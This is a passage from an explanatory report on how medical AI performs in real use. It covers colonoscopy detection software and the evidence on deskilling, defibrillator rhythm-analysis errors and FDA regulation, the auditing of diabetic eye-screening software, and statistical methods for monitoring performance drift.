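In routine practice, doctors can also switch the software off or ignore it. Patel's team mentions underuse as a possible reason for its result, according to The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe*. The veterans' study did not record which colonoscopies used the software. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 of the study's doctors. About three quarters said they used the software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, and half said it gave too many false alerts. If doctors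 had used it in 70% of all colonoscopies, with a gain of seven points in those, the average gain would have been 4.9 points. The 70% is an assumption, but partial use could explain the whole difference from the pooled trials.

Studies differ on whether the software helps less skilled doctors more. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial at centers that already found many adenomas, did not show a significant increase in the ADR, although junior doctors benefited. At the veterans' hospitals, the software helped doctors at every starting level by a similar amount, including those with an ADR above 65%, although Dominitz had expected it to help weaker doctors most.

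Most of the extra polyps that doctors find with the software are very small. Xu pooled 13 trials and found that the software helped doctors find more polyps of 5 millimeters or less but made almost no difference for larger ones. The result for small polyps was very uncertain. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that the software slightly increased the share of patients in whom doctors found advanced growths, the most dangerous kind, from 11.5% to 12.7%. In a trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, that share was 34.6% without the software and 34.8% with it, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*.

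The ADR is only an indirect measure of protection against cancer. A doctor who finds many adenomas unaided is probably thorough, and so probably misses few dangerous ones. Software that mainly adds tiny adenomas can raise the ADR without giving patients the same protection. In the pooled trials, the software also led doctors to remove almost two extra harmless polyps for every ten colonoscopies.

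A large analysis of US health records found fewer later cancers in the "AI era". HMP Global Learning Network reports that 0.11% of patients in that period developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% of matched patients from earlier years. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) quotes the analysis's lead author, Muhammad Ali Butt, on the need for data from dozens of health systems. But things other than the software may have changed between the two periods. The records also list advanced adenomas in fewer than 0.2% of patients, so they probably omit most of what doctors found. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, no randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

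Expert panels reached three different conclusions in 2025. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommended the software, while acknowledging that the benefit was small and uncertain and that patients would have more follow-up examinations. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. A panel for the medical journal BMJ recommended against the software in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The American association and the BMJ had collaborated on the evidence review (The Hospitalist, 2025), so they probably disagreed about how to weigh a small, uncertain benefit against the extra examinations. All three positions came before the results from the veterans' hospitals.

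### The Polish study

Budzyń and colleagues studied four clinics that began using detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change to give doctors time to get used to the software.

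| | Colonoscopies | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The ADR without the software fell by 6.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

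The researchers think doctors came to rely on the software and became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors who used such software during colonoscopy moved their eyes less. Still, they describe deskilling as a possibility and call for randomized studies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their result did not mean doctors should avoid AI.

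If the software caused the fall, it seems more likely that doctors were paying less attention than that they had lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, but a doctor can start searching less carefully within days. Doctors might also become attentive again soon after they stop using the software.

A heavier workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

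The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. The later group was slightly younger, which tends to lower the ADR, but included more men, which tends to raise it. The researchers did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of all patients. *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male doctors, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for two thirds of the total fall. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Some of those high starting rates may have been due to luck, in which case they would have fallen even without the software.

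The detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. We would expect a drop like this if rushed doctors or different patients had lowered detection in every examination, but also if doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the software was on or off. This figure therefore doesn't distinguish between those explanations.

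There was no sign that doctors missed more of the dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and six cancers before the change and eight after. These counts are too small to be very reassuring.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. This is easier to record than the ADR because it does not require a laboratory result.

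| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Their rate afterward was 36.3%, higher than in the first phase, but the increase almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients, who were older by then, so it is weak evidence that the doctors had learned from the software. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, but the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

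Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using the software, in which case both results could be correct.

A Japanese hospital, described in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Okumura and colleagues, provides a closer comparison with Poland. It installed the software in half of its examination rooms, so doctors kept switching between working with and without it. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, performed by 53 doctors according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without the software did not decline, and doctors who had started with a high ADR continued to improve. But doctors may improve over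 three years anyway, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and this could hide some loss of skill from relying on the software.

The evidence for lasting deskilling is therefore weak. It remains plausible that doctors pay less attention while switching between working with and without the software, but only the Polish study has found this, and the doctors' workload changed at the same time.

### How lost skill can make the software look better

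Whether colonoscopy software appears to help depends on the comparison a clinic makes. The natural one is between colonoscopies done with and without the software during the same months. In the Polish clinics, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of about three points. But the rate was 28.4% before the software arrived, and compared with that, 25.3% is a loss of about three points. Both differences could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

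In this example with invented numbers, a clinic examines 1,000 patients a year, 500 of whom have one adenoma each. At first, its doctors find 300 of the 500 adenomas without the software. The software never changes, and it always leads them to 30% of the adenomas they would otherwise miss, but the doctors gradually get worse at searching. The table shows how many adenomas they would find in a year if they always worked without the software or always with it.

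| | Without the software | With the software | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 300 | – | – |
| First year | 300 | 360 | 60 |
| Third year | 250 | 325 | 75 |
| Fifth year | 200 | 290 | 90 |

By the fifth year, the doctors find fewer adenomas with the software than they did before the clinic bought it, yet the software appears 50% more useful than when it was new. If doctors find a share *s* of adenomas unaided and the software leads them to a share *c* of the rest, its apparent gain is *c* × (1 − *s*), which grows as *s* falls. Randomly choosing which patients get the software would not prevent this distortion, because the same doctors treat both groups.

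The veterans' study used a comparison group of doctors whose facilities had not received the software, so its gain of 4.9 points cannot come from a loss of skill in that group. But the study did not measure how well doctors at the equipped facilities could still work without the software, and Dominitz and colleagues say the risk of deskilling remains undetermined.

To measure both the benefit and any loss of skill, a health system would have to record each doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) before the software arrives, switch the software off on randomly chosen days afterward, and keep some facilities without it to account for changes in patients and equipment. The veterans' health system can no longer do all of this because it decided, based on the study's results, to buy the software for all its facilities.

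## Defibrillators that decide on their own whether to shock

The programs described so far give their output to a doctor, who can overrule it. An automated external defibrillator (AED), the portable device on the walls of airports and offices, usually works without a doctor. Almost anyone can use it on a person who has collapsed and is not breathing normally. Its software reads the heart rhythm and decides whether to recommend an electric shock. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Use of the automatic external defibrillator in the Netherlands* (2002) dates the first use of such a device to 1980.

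The shock is mainly for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The Dutch council estimates that the chance of survival then falls by about 10% a minute, so the patient could die waiting for an expert to read the ECG. A shock can also stop ventricular tachycardia, in which the lower chambers beat very fast, sometimes without producing a pulse. It does not help in asystole, when the heart has no electrical activity.

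### From heart rhythm to decision

The rescuer sticks two pads on the person's chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal and can also deliver the shock. Chest compressions must stop during the analysis because they distort the signal, as *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* explains. The software needs only a few seconds of heart rhythm. The device tested in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* uses five seconds.

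Like a rule-based ECG program, the software filters the signal, measures some of its features and compares them with thresholds, but it has only two possible outputs, shock or no shock. One manufacturer's manual, in *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*, mentions the "waviness" of the baseline, which helps because a normal ECG is nearly flat between heartbeats, while in fibrillation it keeps moving. Other possible features are the heart rate and the width and height of the waves. If the software decides on a shock, a fully automatic device delivers it, and a semi-automatic one tells the rescuer to press a button.

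The voltage below which a defibrillator treats a signal as asystole can determine whether it gives a shock. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose upper heart chambers were fibrillating while the lower ones beat slowly. The device at first correctly advised no shock. Then the slow beats stopped, leaving only small ripples from the upper chambers, and the device misclassified these as ventricular fibrillation and gave a shock. It treated any signal below 0.08 millivolts as asystole, whereas other devices set that limit at 0.1 to 0.2. The ripples measured between 0.08 and 0.2 millivolts, so a device with the highest limit would not have made this mistake, but it would also miss some ventricular fibrillation with very small waves.

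### The 1997 performance goals

In 1997 the American Heart Association published goals for this software, with a separate goal for each class of rhythm.

| Rhythm | Right decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation (large waves) | Shock | Sensitivity above 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Sensitivity above 75% |
| Normal sinus rhythm | No shock | Specificity above 99% |
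| Other organized rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | Specificity above 95% |
| Asystole | No shock | Specificity above 95% |
| Fine ventricular fibrillation (small waves) and other ventricular tachycardia | Unclear | None; report the result |

The goals allow a device to miss up to ten in 100 cases of coarse fibrillation, but to shock only one in 100 people with a normal rhythm. HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* explains that the goals reflect the risks and benefits of shocking each rhythm. A shock can cause ventricular fibrillation in a heart that was beating normally, which might be the case if the person had only fainted or an earlier shock had already restored the rhythm.

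A missed fibrillation can also be fatal, but the device gets another chance to detect it, since rescuers normally pause for a new analysis every two minutes. The errors are not independent, because a rhythm that is hard to recognize may still be hard two minutes later. A device with 90% sensitivity would therefore catch fewer than the 99% of cases expected from two independent analyses. The Dutch estimate implies that the two-minute delay alone would also reduce the patient's remaining chance of survival by about a fifth.

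Manufacturers check their software against these goals on stored recordings. The association recommended that three experts agree on each rhythm, which probably leaves out some of the most ambiguous ones. The recordings are also free of interference from movement.

### Errors in real cardiac arrests

Defibrillators store the heart rhythm and the decision, so researchers can check both later. For *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), a paramedic and a physician independently reviewed recordings that Boston's emergency services made from 1995 to 1997. Other researchers have since done similar reviews.

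| Study | Shockable rhythms counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1995–1997 | All ventricular fibrillation and tachycardia | 81.0% | 99.9% |
| *Inaccurate treatment decisions of automated external defibrillators* (2015) | Including fine fibrillation | 84% | 96% |
| Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* | Coarse fibrillation | 99% | 98% |
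| *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* | Excluding fine fibrillation | 94.9% | 99.3% |

The two lowest sensitivities come from the studies that included fine fibrillation, for which the 1997 goals set no standard, but this only partly explains the low figures. In the 2015 study, the devices missed 23 of 148 shockable rhythms, and the reviewers blamed fine fibrillation alone for seven of these. Excluding those seven would raise the sensitivity to 89% at most. The study covered only 135 patients, so a few difficult ones could also have had a large effect.

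The causes of the errors varied more between the studies. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* reports 132 errors in 3,448 episodes in Boston, with operators causing slightly more than half of the errors. A typical mistake was moving the patient during the analysis. In the 2015 study, interference from outside the heart explained 16 of the 48 wrong decisions, but in 17 the algorithm was wrong on a signal without such interference.

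Zijlstra and colleagues examined 3,310 analyses from 1,114 Dutch recordings and attributed 72% of errors to operators or the circumstances of use. That 72% includes 59 cases in which the device advised a shock but nobody received one, usually because the rescuer did not deliver it or someone had removed the device. Of the 70 analyses that gave the wrong advice, 35 were due to the device, 34 were due to the operator and one was unexplained. Of the 26 of these that wrongly advised no shock, 20 were due to the device.

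Zijlstra and colleagues' suggestion that fully automatic devices might prevent most of the errors seems too optimistic. Even if these devices prevented all 59 failures to deliver a shock, more than half of the 129 errors would remain, and they can still misread a patient's heart rhythm while someone is moving the patient.

The missed shocks seem to have done more harm than the unnecessary ones. In the 2015 study, the reviewers judged that a missing or late shock mattered in six cases. Four of those patients survived with some neurological damage. The devices gave 15 unnecessary shocks, and none made the patient's rhythm worse. In the Dutch study, only two of the wrongly advised shocks changed the rhythm. But most of these patients were probably in cardiac arrest already, so these results are little help in judging the danger to someone who has only fainted.

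### Why the FDA tightened approval

For 30 years, American manufacturers could sell a new defibrillator by showing that it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA ended this in 2015, after growing concerned about recalls and malfunction reports. Its notice *External Defibrillators; Public Workshop* (2010) describes these as a persistent problem with all types of external defibrillator and all manufacturers. From January 2005 to September 2014, the FDA received about 72,000 malfunction reports, and manufacturers carried out 111 recalls affecting more than two million automated external defibrillators, according to the trade magazine DAIC (2015).

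These totals may make the devices seem less reliable than they were. The FDA acknowledged at a hearing that many malfunctions had occurred during automatic self-tests, when no patient was involved (Sudden Cardiac Arrest Foundation, 2011). The number of devices was also growing, and the agency conceded in its final order that it usually did not know how many were in circulation, so it could not calculate a failure rate (Federal Register, 2015). But it pointed out that a failed self-test can still reveal a defect that would make the device unusable in an emergency.

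The FDA classified recalls by what had gone wrong in the manufacturer's procedures. In *Testimony on Classification of Automatic External Defibrillators*, Carome and Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen report, from FDA figures, that 53% of recalls resulted from poor checks on purchased parts and 39% from poor control of the design. A design fault could be in either the circuits or the software, and the FDA did not publish separate counts of hardware and algorithm faults in these documents. About 66% of the reports of failed devices never gave a root cause.

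In *Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures*, DeLuca, Simpson and colleagues (2012) came closest to counting the failures. They read every report to the FDA from June 1993 to October 2008 in which a patient had died, and found 1,150 failed defibrillation attempts.

| What happened | Reports |
|---|---|
| The device did not deliver a shock it had recommended | 524 |
| It did not complete the rhythm analysis | 252 |
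| The operator disagreed with its analysis | 149 |
| It switched off unexpectedly | 110 |
| It reported a low battery | 54 |
| It never switched on | 37 |

Problems with power or with delivering the shock account for 725 of these, or 63%. Operators disputed the rhythm analysis in only 13%, and some of those operators may have been wrong. The 252 incomplete analyses could have come from the software, a loose pad or a moving patient. Even if the algorithm caused all of these and all the disputed readings, its share would be about 35%. The reports were often incomplete, though, and the two main reviewers agreed on the most likely cause only 56% of the time.

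The new rules mainly govern how manufacturers build and change the devices. The FDA explained that manufacturers had not been required to report many of the changes that led to past recalls. They must now submit any change that affects safety or effectiveness, and the FDA can inspect the factory before approval. They must also file annual reports. In its earlier proposal, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator System* (Federal Register, 2013), the agency expected these reports to supply the missing number of devices in circulation. The FDA did not require a new test of every rhythm algorithm, because it thought most manufacturers already had enough clinical data. In *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, it still advises owners to keep an unapproved device available until they can replace it.

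### Why the rhythm software worked without a doctor

The narrow task is probably the main reason. Hospital ECG programs often misname abnormal rhythms, but a defibrillator only has to decide whether to shock. Confusing atrial fibrillation with a normal rhythm is a serious mistake in a hospital report, but it usually makes no difference in a defibrillator, since neither rhythm calls for a shock. The hard cases are mostly rhythms near the border between shock and no shock, such as fine ventricular fibrillation and asystole.

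It also helps that experts can check the decision from the recording, without a biopsy or a two-year wait to see who develops cancer. The device records its "no shock" decisions too, so reviewers can count the cases it missed, which a clinic that follows up only positive results cannot do. The main gap is that the electrical signal does not show whether the patient had a pulse, which matters for some cases of ventricular tachycardia.

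But a stored recording can lead to improvements only if someone reviews it. Hulleman and colleagues note that hospitals do not routinely retrieve and analyze these ECGs, and Derkenne, Travers and colleagues write that the recordings recovered from public defibrillators vary in quality. The 2015 study recommended reviewing every use and sending the results to rescuers and manufacturers. So storage does more to explain why we know a good deal about the software's accuracy than why the software is accurate.

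The 1997 goals cannot explain why the Boston devices were so cautious, because those devices had a specificity of 99.9% in a study that began two years before the goals appeared. The goals may have influenced later devices, and they gave researchers a common standard. Having separate goals also prevents a good result on an easy rhythm from hiding a bad result on a difficult one. But a device can meet all the goals on clean recordings and still fail in a moving ambulance. *Semiautomated external defibrillator errors in recognizing ventricular fibrillation* (Ballesteros Peña, Lorrio Palomino and Rollán Vallejos, 2013) describes three cases of missed fibrillation. One occurred in a moving ambulance, and pacemaker signals were the apparent cause of the other two.

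Another reason is the setting in which the defibrillator is used. On a street or in an airport, the alternative to an imperfect defibrillator is often no shock until an ambulance arrives. In a hospital, trained staff can read the rhythm themselves, and *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital* reports that using AEDs there appears to have reduced survival. Pausing chest compressions while the AED analyzes the rhythm may be partly responsible, because interruptions lower the chance that a shock will work. An algorithm can therefore be equally accurate in both settings but help patients in only one.

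### Failures that leave no recording

A review of stored recordings cannot include a defibrillator that never switched on. Reports to the FDA do include such failures, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. A bystander wrongly told that no shock is needed cannot know that the patient is in ventricular fibrillation. Recordings are therefore better for finding errors in the algorithm, and reports for finding broken hardware. Adding the failures from both sources would not give an overall failure rate, because the sources cover different devices and the reports lack a reliable denominator.

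The field studies also provide little evidence on the strictest goal, which is for normal rhythms. The Boston and Dutch specificities combine all the rhythms that should not be shocked, and in cardiac arrest many of these are asystole or other rhythms without a pulse. To show with 95% confidence that a device wrongly shocks fewer than 1% of people with a normal rhythm, researchers would need error-free results on recordings from about 300 such people. One manufacturer tested its software on 2,210 samples of normal rhythm, but these came from a stored collection rather than from people who had collapsed.

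## Auditing eye-screening software in use, and who must do the checking

Software that grades photographs of the eye resembles a defibrillator in two ways. Its main decision is simply whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist, and some clinics act on it before any doctor has looked at the photograph. The photograph also stays on file, so experts can grade it again later. In India, researchers did this with photographs from four and a half years of routine use.

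Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed. Treatment greatly lowers the risk of blindness, but people often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes.

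The grading software is a neural network trained on photographs graded by eye doctors. It usually checks whether a photograph is clear enough before grading it. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* summarizes the early results. In 2016, a Google network trained on more than 128,000 photographs had sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93% on two test collections. Two years later, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first program allowed to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor's interpretation. In a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, it had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

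### Seven programs on the same photographs

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven eye-screening programs, one of them FDA-approved, on 311,604 stored photographs from 23,724 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, according to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. All seven programs read the same photographs, so differences between patients cannot explain that range.

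They may explain some of the gap between these results and earlier ones. The definition of disease may also contribute, because Lee's team counted even mild retinopathy as a reason for referral, while the IDx-DR trial counted only disease that was more than mild. A program built to ignore mild cases would score badly under the definition Lee's team used.

The negative predictive value (NPV) ranged from 82.7% to 93.7%. At the lower end, about one in six patients the program cleared had the disease.

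*Real-World Evaluation* also reports a newer comparison from public clinics in India, in which the programs' results varied even more. Sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%. The program with the highest share of correct answers, 88.4%, found only 68.3% of the people with disease. It scored highest because most of the people tested were healthy and it rarely flagged them.

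Accuracy also depends on the camera and the person using it. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a program built with photographs that clinical experts took in hospitals, through pupils widened with eye drops. In a study of 11,199 people across 20 regions of India, field workers went from house to house and took photographs with handheld cameras, without using drops. The program's sensitivity in that study was 72% and its specificity was 86%.

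### Photographs the software would not grade

Google's network ran into a different problem in Thailand. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures in batches to a specialist, whose answers typically took another one or two weeks. The network could produce a result within minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried it.

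The developers had set the software to reject unclear photographs, which protects its accuracy. But MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Clinics told patients whose pictures were rejected to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures. The software also needed an internet connection, and at one clinic a slow connection limited the nurses to ten patients in the first two hours.

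Sensitivity and specificity usually exclude photographs that the software rejects, so they can omit most of the unnecessary referrals. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 people, 50 of whom need a specialist, and the software rejects a fifth of the pictures at random. It grades the other 800 with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 36 people correctly and 38 wrongly. The clinic also refers the 200 people with rejected pictures, 190 of whom are healthy. Rejections therefore cause 190 of the 228 unnecessary referrals.

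A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), found that the software had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease in 7,651 patients. Specialists checked every photograph as a safety measure. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons including disease, unclear photographs and poor vision.

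### The audit in India

The same Google system, called ARDA, has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, mostly through the Aravind eye hospitals. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, measured how well it worked there between January 2019 and July 2023. Their team included staff from Google, its sister company Verily, and Aravind.

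About once a quarter, the researchers drew some 400 photographs at random from all those ARDA had graded, across all its users. Three American eye doctors, from a pool of 20, graded each one. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind patients at 45 sites, with one photograph each, or roughly 1% of the photographs. The random sample included people the software had cleared as well as people it had flagged, so the researchers could calculate its sensitivity.

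| Grade | Eye doctors | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Could not grade | 596 | 947 |
| No retinopathy | 3,258 | 2,652 |
| Mild | 126 | 264 |
| Moderate | 411 | 417 |
| Severe | 37 | 123 |
| Proliferative | 109 | 134 |

For severe or proliferative disease, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% (confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and a specificity of 96.4%. Its positive predictive value was 50.7%, so about half of its reports of advanced disease were wrong. It missed four advanced cases but graded all four as moderate. The clinics also refer people with moderate disease, so everyone in the sample with advanced disease got a referral.

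With no misses among 146 advanced cases, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the program has referred at least 22,200 people with advanced disease, an estimate that assumes it missed none. At a 2% rate, it would have missed about 450.

The result was slightly worse for sight-threatening disease, a broader category that includes swelling in the center of the retina. Sensitivity was 95.9%, and 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease would not have been referred. About 10% of people in the sample had it, so in a population of 600,000 the software would have cleared roughly 2,200 people with the disease. The number sent home may be lower, because clinics referred anyone with a problem in either eye and the audit covered only one eye per patient.

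These figures are about as good as those from earlier studies of the same system, so the Indian program is one of the few cases where accuracy in use clearly matched accuracy in tests. Some of the reasons are probably specific to this program. ARDA's developers had trained the software partly on photographs from Indian hospitals, and it did not grade the photographs it was most likely to get wrong.

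ARDA rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, and 32.5% of those from people over 60. The eye doctors rejected only 13.1% overall. ARDA's reported sensitivity is closer to 129 correct grades out of 133 than to 142 out of 146, so it had probably rejected about 13 photographs in which the doctors could see advanced disease. Those patients still qualified for a referral, but so did many healthy people. Under the clinics' rule, at least 1,621 of the 4,537 photographs (36%) required a referral, 947 of them only because the software could not grade them. Staff could widen the patient's pupils with drops and try again, so the clinics may have referred a smaller share of patients.

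The audit also has weaknesses that favor the software. The researchers kept only photographs on which all three doctors reached agreement, which removes some of the hardest cases. The doctors worked from the same photographs as the software, so neither could see damage outside the frame, and swelling is hard to detect in a photograph. The audit cannot show whether the referred patients went to the hospital or kept their sight.

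It also measures average performance better than drift. The 146 advanced cases came from about 18 quarters, or eight per quarter. If sensitivity had dropped to 80% for three months, there was about a one in six chance that the doctors would find no misses among that quarter's eight cases. The sample had only about three advanced cases per site, too few to reveal one clinic with a faulty camera.

### How many cases an audit needs

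The number of diseased people that researchers need to estimate a sensitivity *S* to within a margin *d* is approximately

n = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or 139 people with the disease. In a random sample with a prevalence of 5%, the experts would have to grade about 2,780 people to find them.

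| Margin | Diseased people needed | Random sample at 5% prevalence | Random sample at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 13,900 |
| 3 points | 385 | 7,700 | 38,500 |
| 2 points | 865 | 17,300 | 86,500 |

Measuring specificity takes far fewer cases than measuring sensitivity, because nearly everyone in the sample is healthy. About 150 random cases would be enough to estimate a specificity near 90% to within five points. A clinic with a small budget can learn how often its software raises false alarms long before it learns how much disease the software misses.

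These numbers are for a single estimate. An audit of 45 sites with the same margin at each would need about 125,000 people. Detecting a change takes more cases than making one estimate. Reliably telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 diseased people in each group, as calculated earlier for trials, so a quarterly audit at 5% prevalence would need about 4,000 people each time. If three doctors graded each photograph, as in India, that would be about 12,000 readings.

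### Choosing which cases to check

An audit can estimate sensitivity more precisely from the same number of readings by sampling more heavily from patients whose scores fell just below the software's threshold. The estimate is uncertain mainly because we don't know how many of the patients the software cleared have the disease, and many of those who do probably have scores in that range. Checking more flagged patients hardly improves the estimate, even though about half of them have the disease.

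In this invented example, a program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has screened 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 have the disease.

| Group | People | With the disease | Experts check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,250 | 4,500 | 280 |
| Cleared, score just below the threshold | 10,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cleared, low score | 80,750 | 100 | 1,500 |

The experts find the share of diseased people in each sample and multiply it by the size of the group. With 2,780 readings, this estimates sensitivity to within about 3.6 points instead of five. A purely random sample would need to be about twice as large to be as precise.

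The last row is the weak point because the experts should find only about two cases there, and each one stands for 54 people. If they happened to find none, they would estimate the sensitivity at about 92%, and if they found four, at 88%. Dropping this group because it yields so few cases would prevent the audit from finding a kind of disease that the software misses with complete confidence.

If an audit depends on patients' later health, as with interval cancers in mammography, the vendor may have replaced the program before the results are available. Ordinary medical records are little help in checking the people the software cleared, because many of them have no further examination. At the diabetes clinics in the Indian program, patients had only a photograph and a grade from ARDA. So a health service has to re-grade a sample of cleared patients' photographs or invite some of those patients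 for a full examination.

### Warnings that do not need a diagnosis

Since experts are expensive, some monitoring methods look for signs of a problem without first finding out which patients are ill. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, sort the changes that can occur after release into three types. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a clinic buys a new camera. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common. In concept drift, the same input calls for a different answer, which would happen if new guidelines required clinics to refer patients with mild retinopathy.

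Dolin and colleagues propose two statistical tests. The first asks whether recent data differ from the data before release by more than chance would explain. If they do, the second asks whether performance has fallen by more than an amount τ that the clinic has decided in advance it can tolerate:

performance before − performance now > τ

A clinic can run the first test on inputs alone, with little effort. It could compare the brightness and sharpness of this month's photographs with last year's. But the test can detect harmless changes, such as those from a new camera that doesn't make the software less accurate. It can also miss concept drift, which can reduce accuracy even when the photographs stay the same. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If a clinic monitors 20 unrelated features every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get at least one false alarm in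 64% of months. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control for this.

The clinic can also watch the share of people the software flags. This revealed the effect of the mammography upgrade in Scotland, but it is a poor way to detect a slow loss of sensitivity.

The second test still requires correct diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that these are often late, costly or unavailable, and they list reducing the number needed as an unsolved problem. So an input alarm is best used to decide when to pay for an expert audit. A group of experts convened by the British medical regulator adds, in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (2026), that the response should depend on the drift's speed and severity.

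Another approach uses disagreement between models. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes a system for monitoring programs that look for bleeding in brain scans. The Stanford team trained five other models to do the same task and counted how many agreed with the commercial program on each scan. If few agree, the system warns the radiologist to look more closely. The hospital does not need access to the commercial program's inner workings, which vendors rarely give.

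The team tested this on nearly 3,000 scans. The warnings improved accuracy at every prevalence when the program reported a bleed, but false warnings often outweighed the benefit when it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare. The example from the first section shows why. That program clears 9,415 of 10,000 people and misses 10 cases among them. If the warning system caught eight of the ten mistakes and raised a false warning for only 5% of the correct answers, radiologists would get 470 false warnings along with the eight useful ones.

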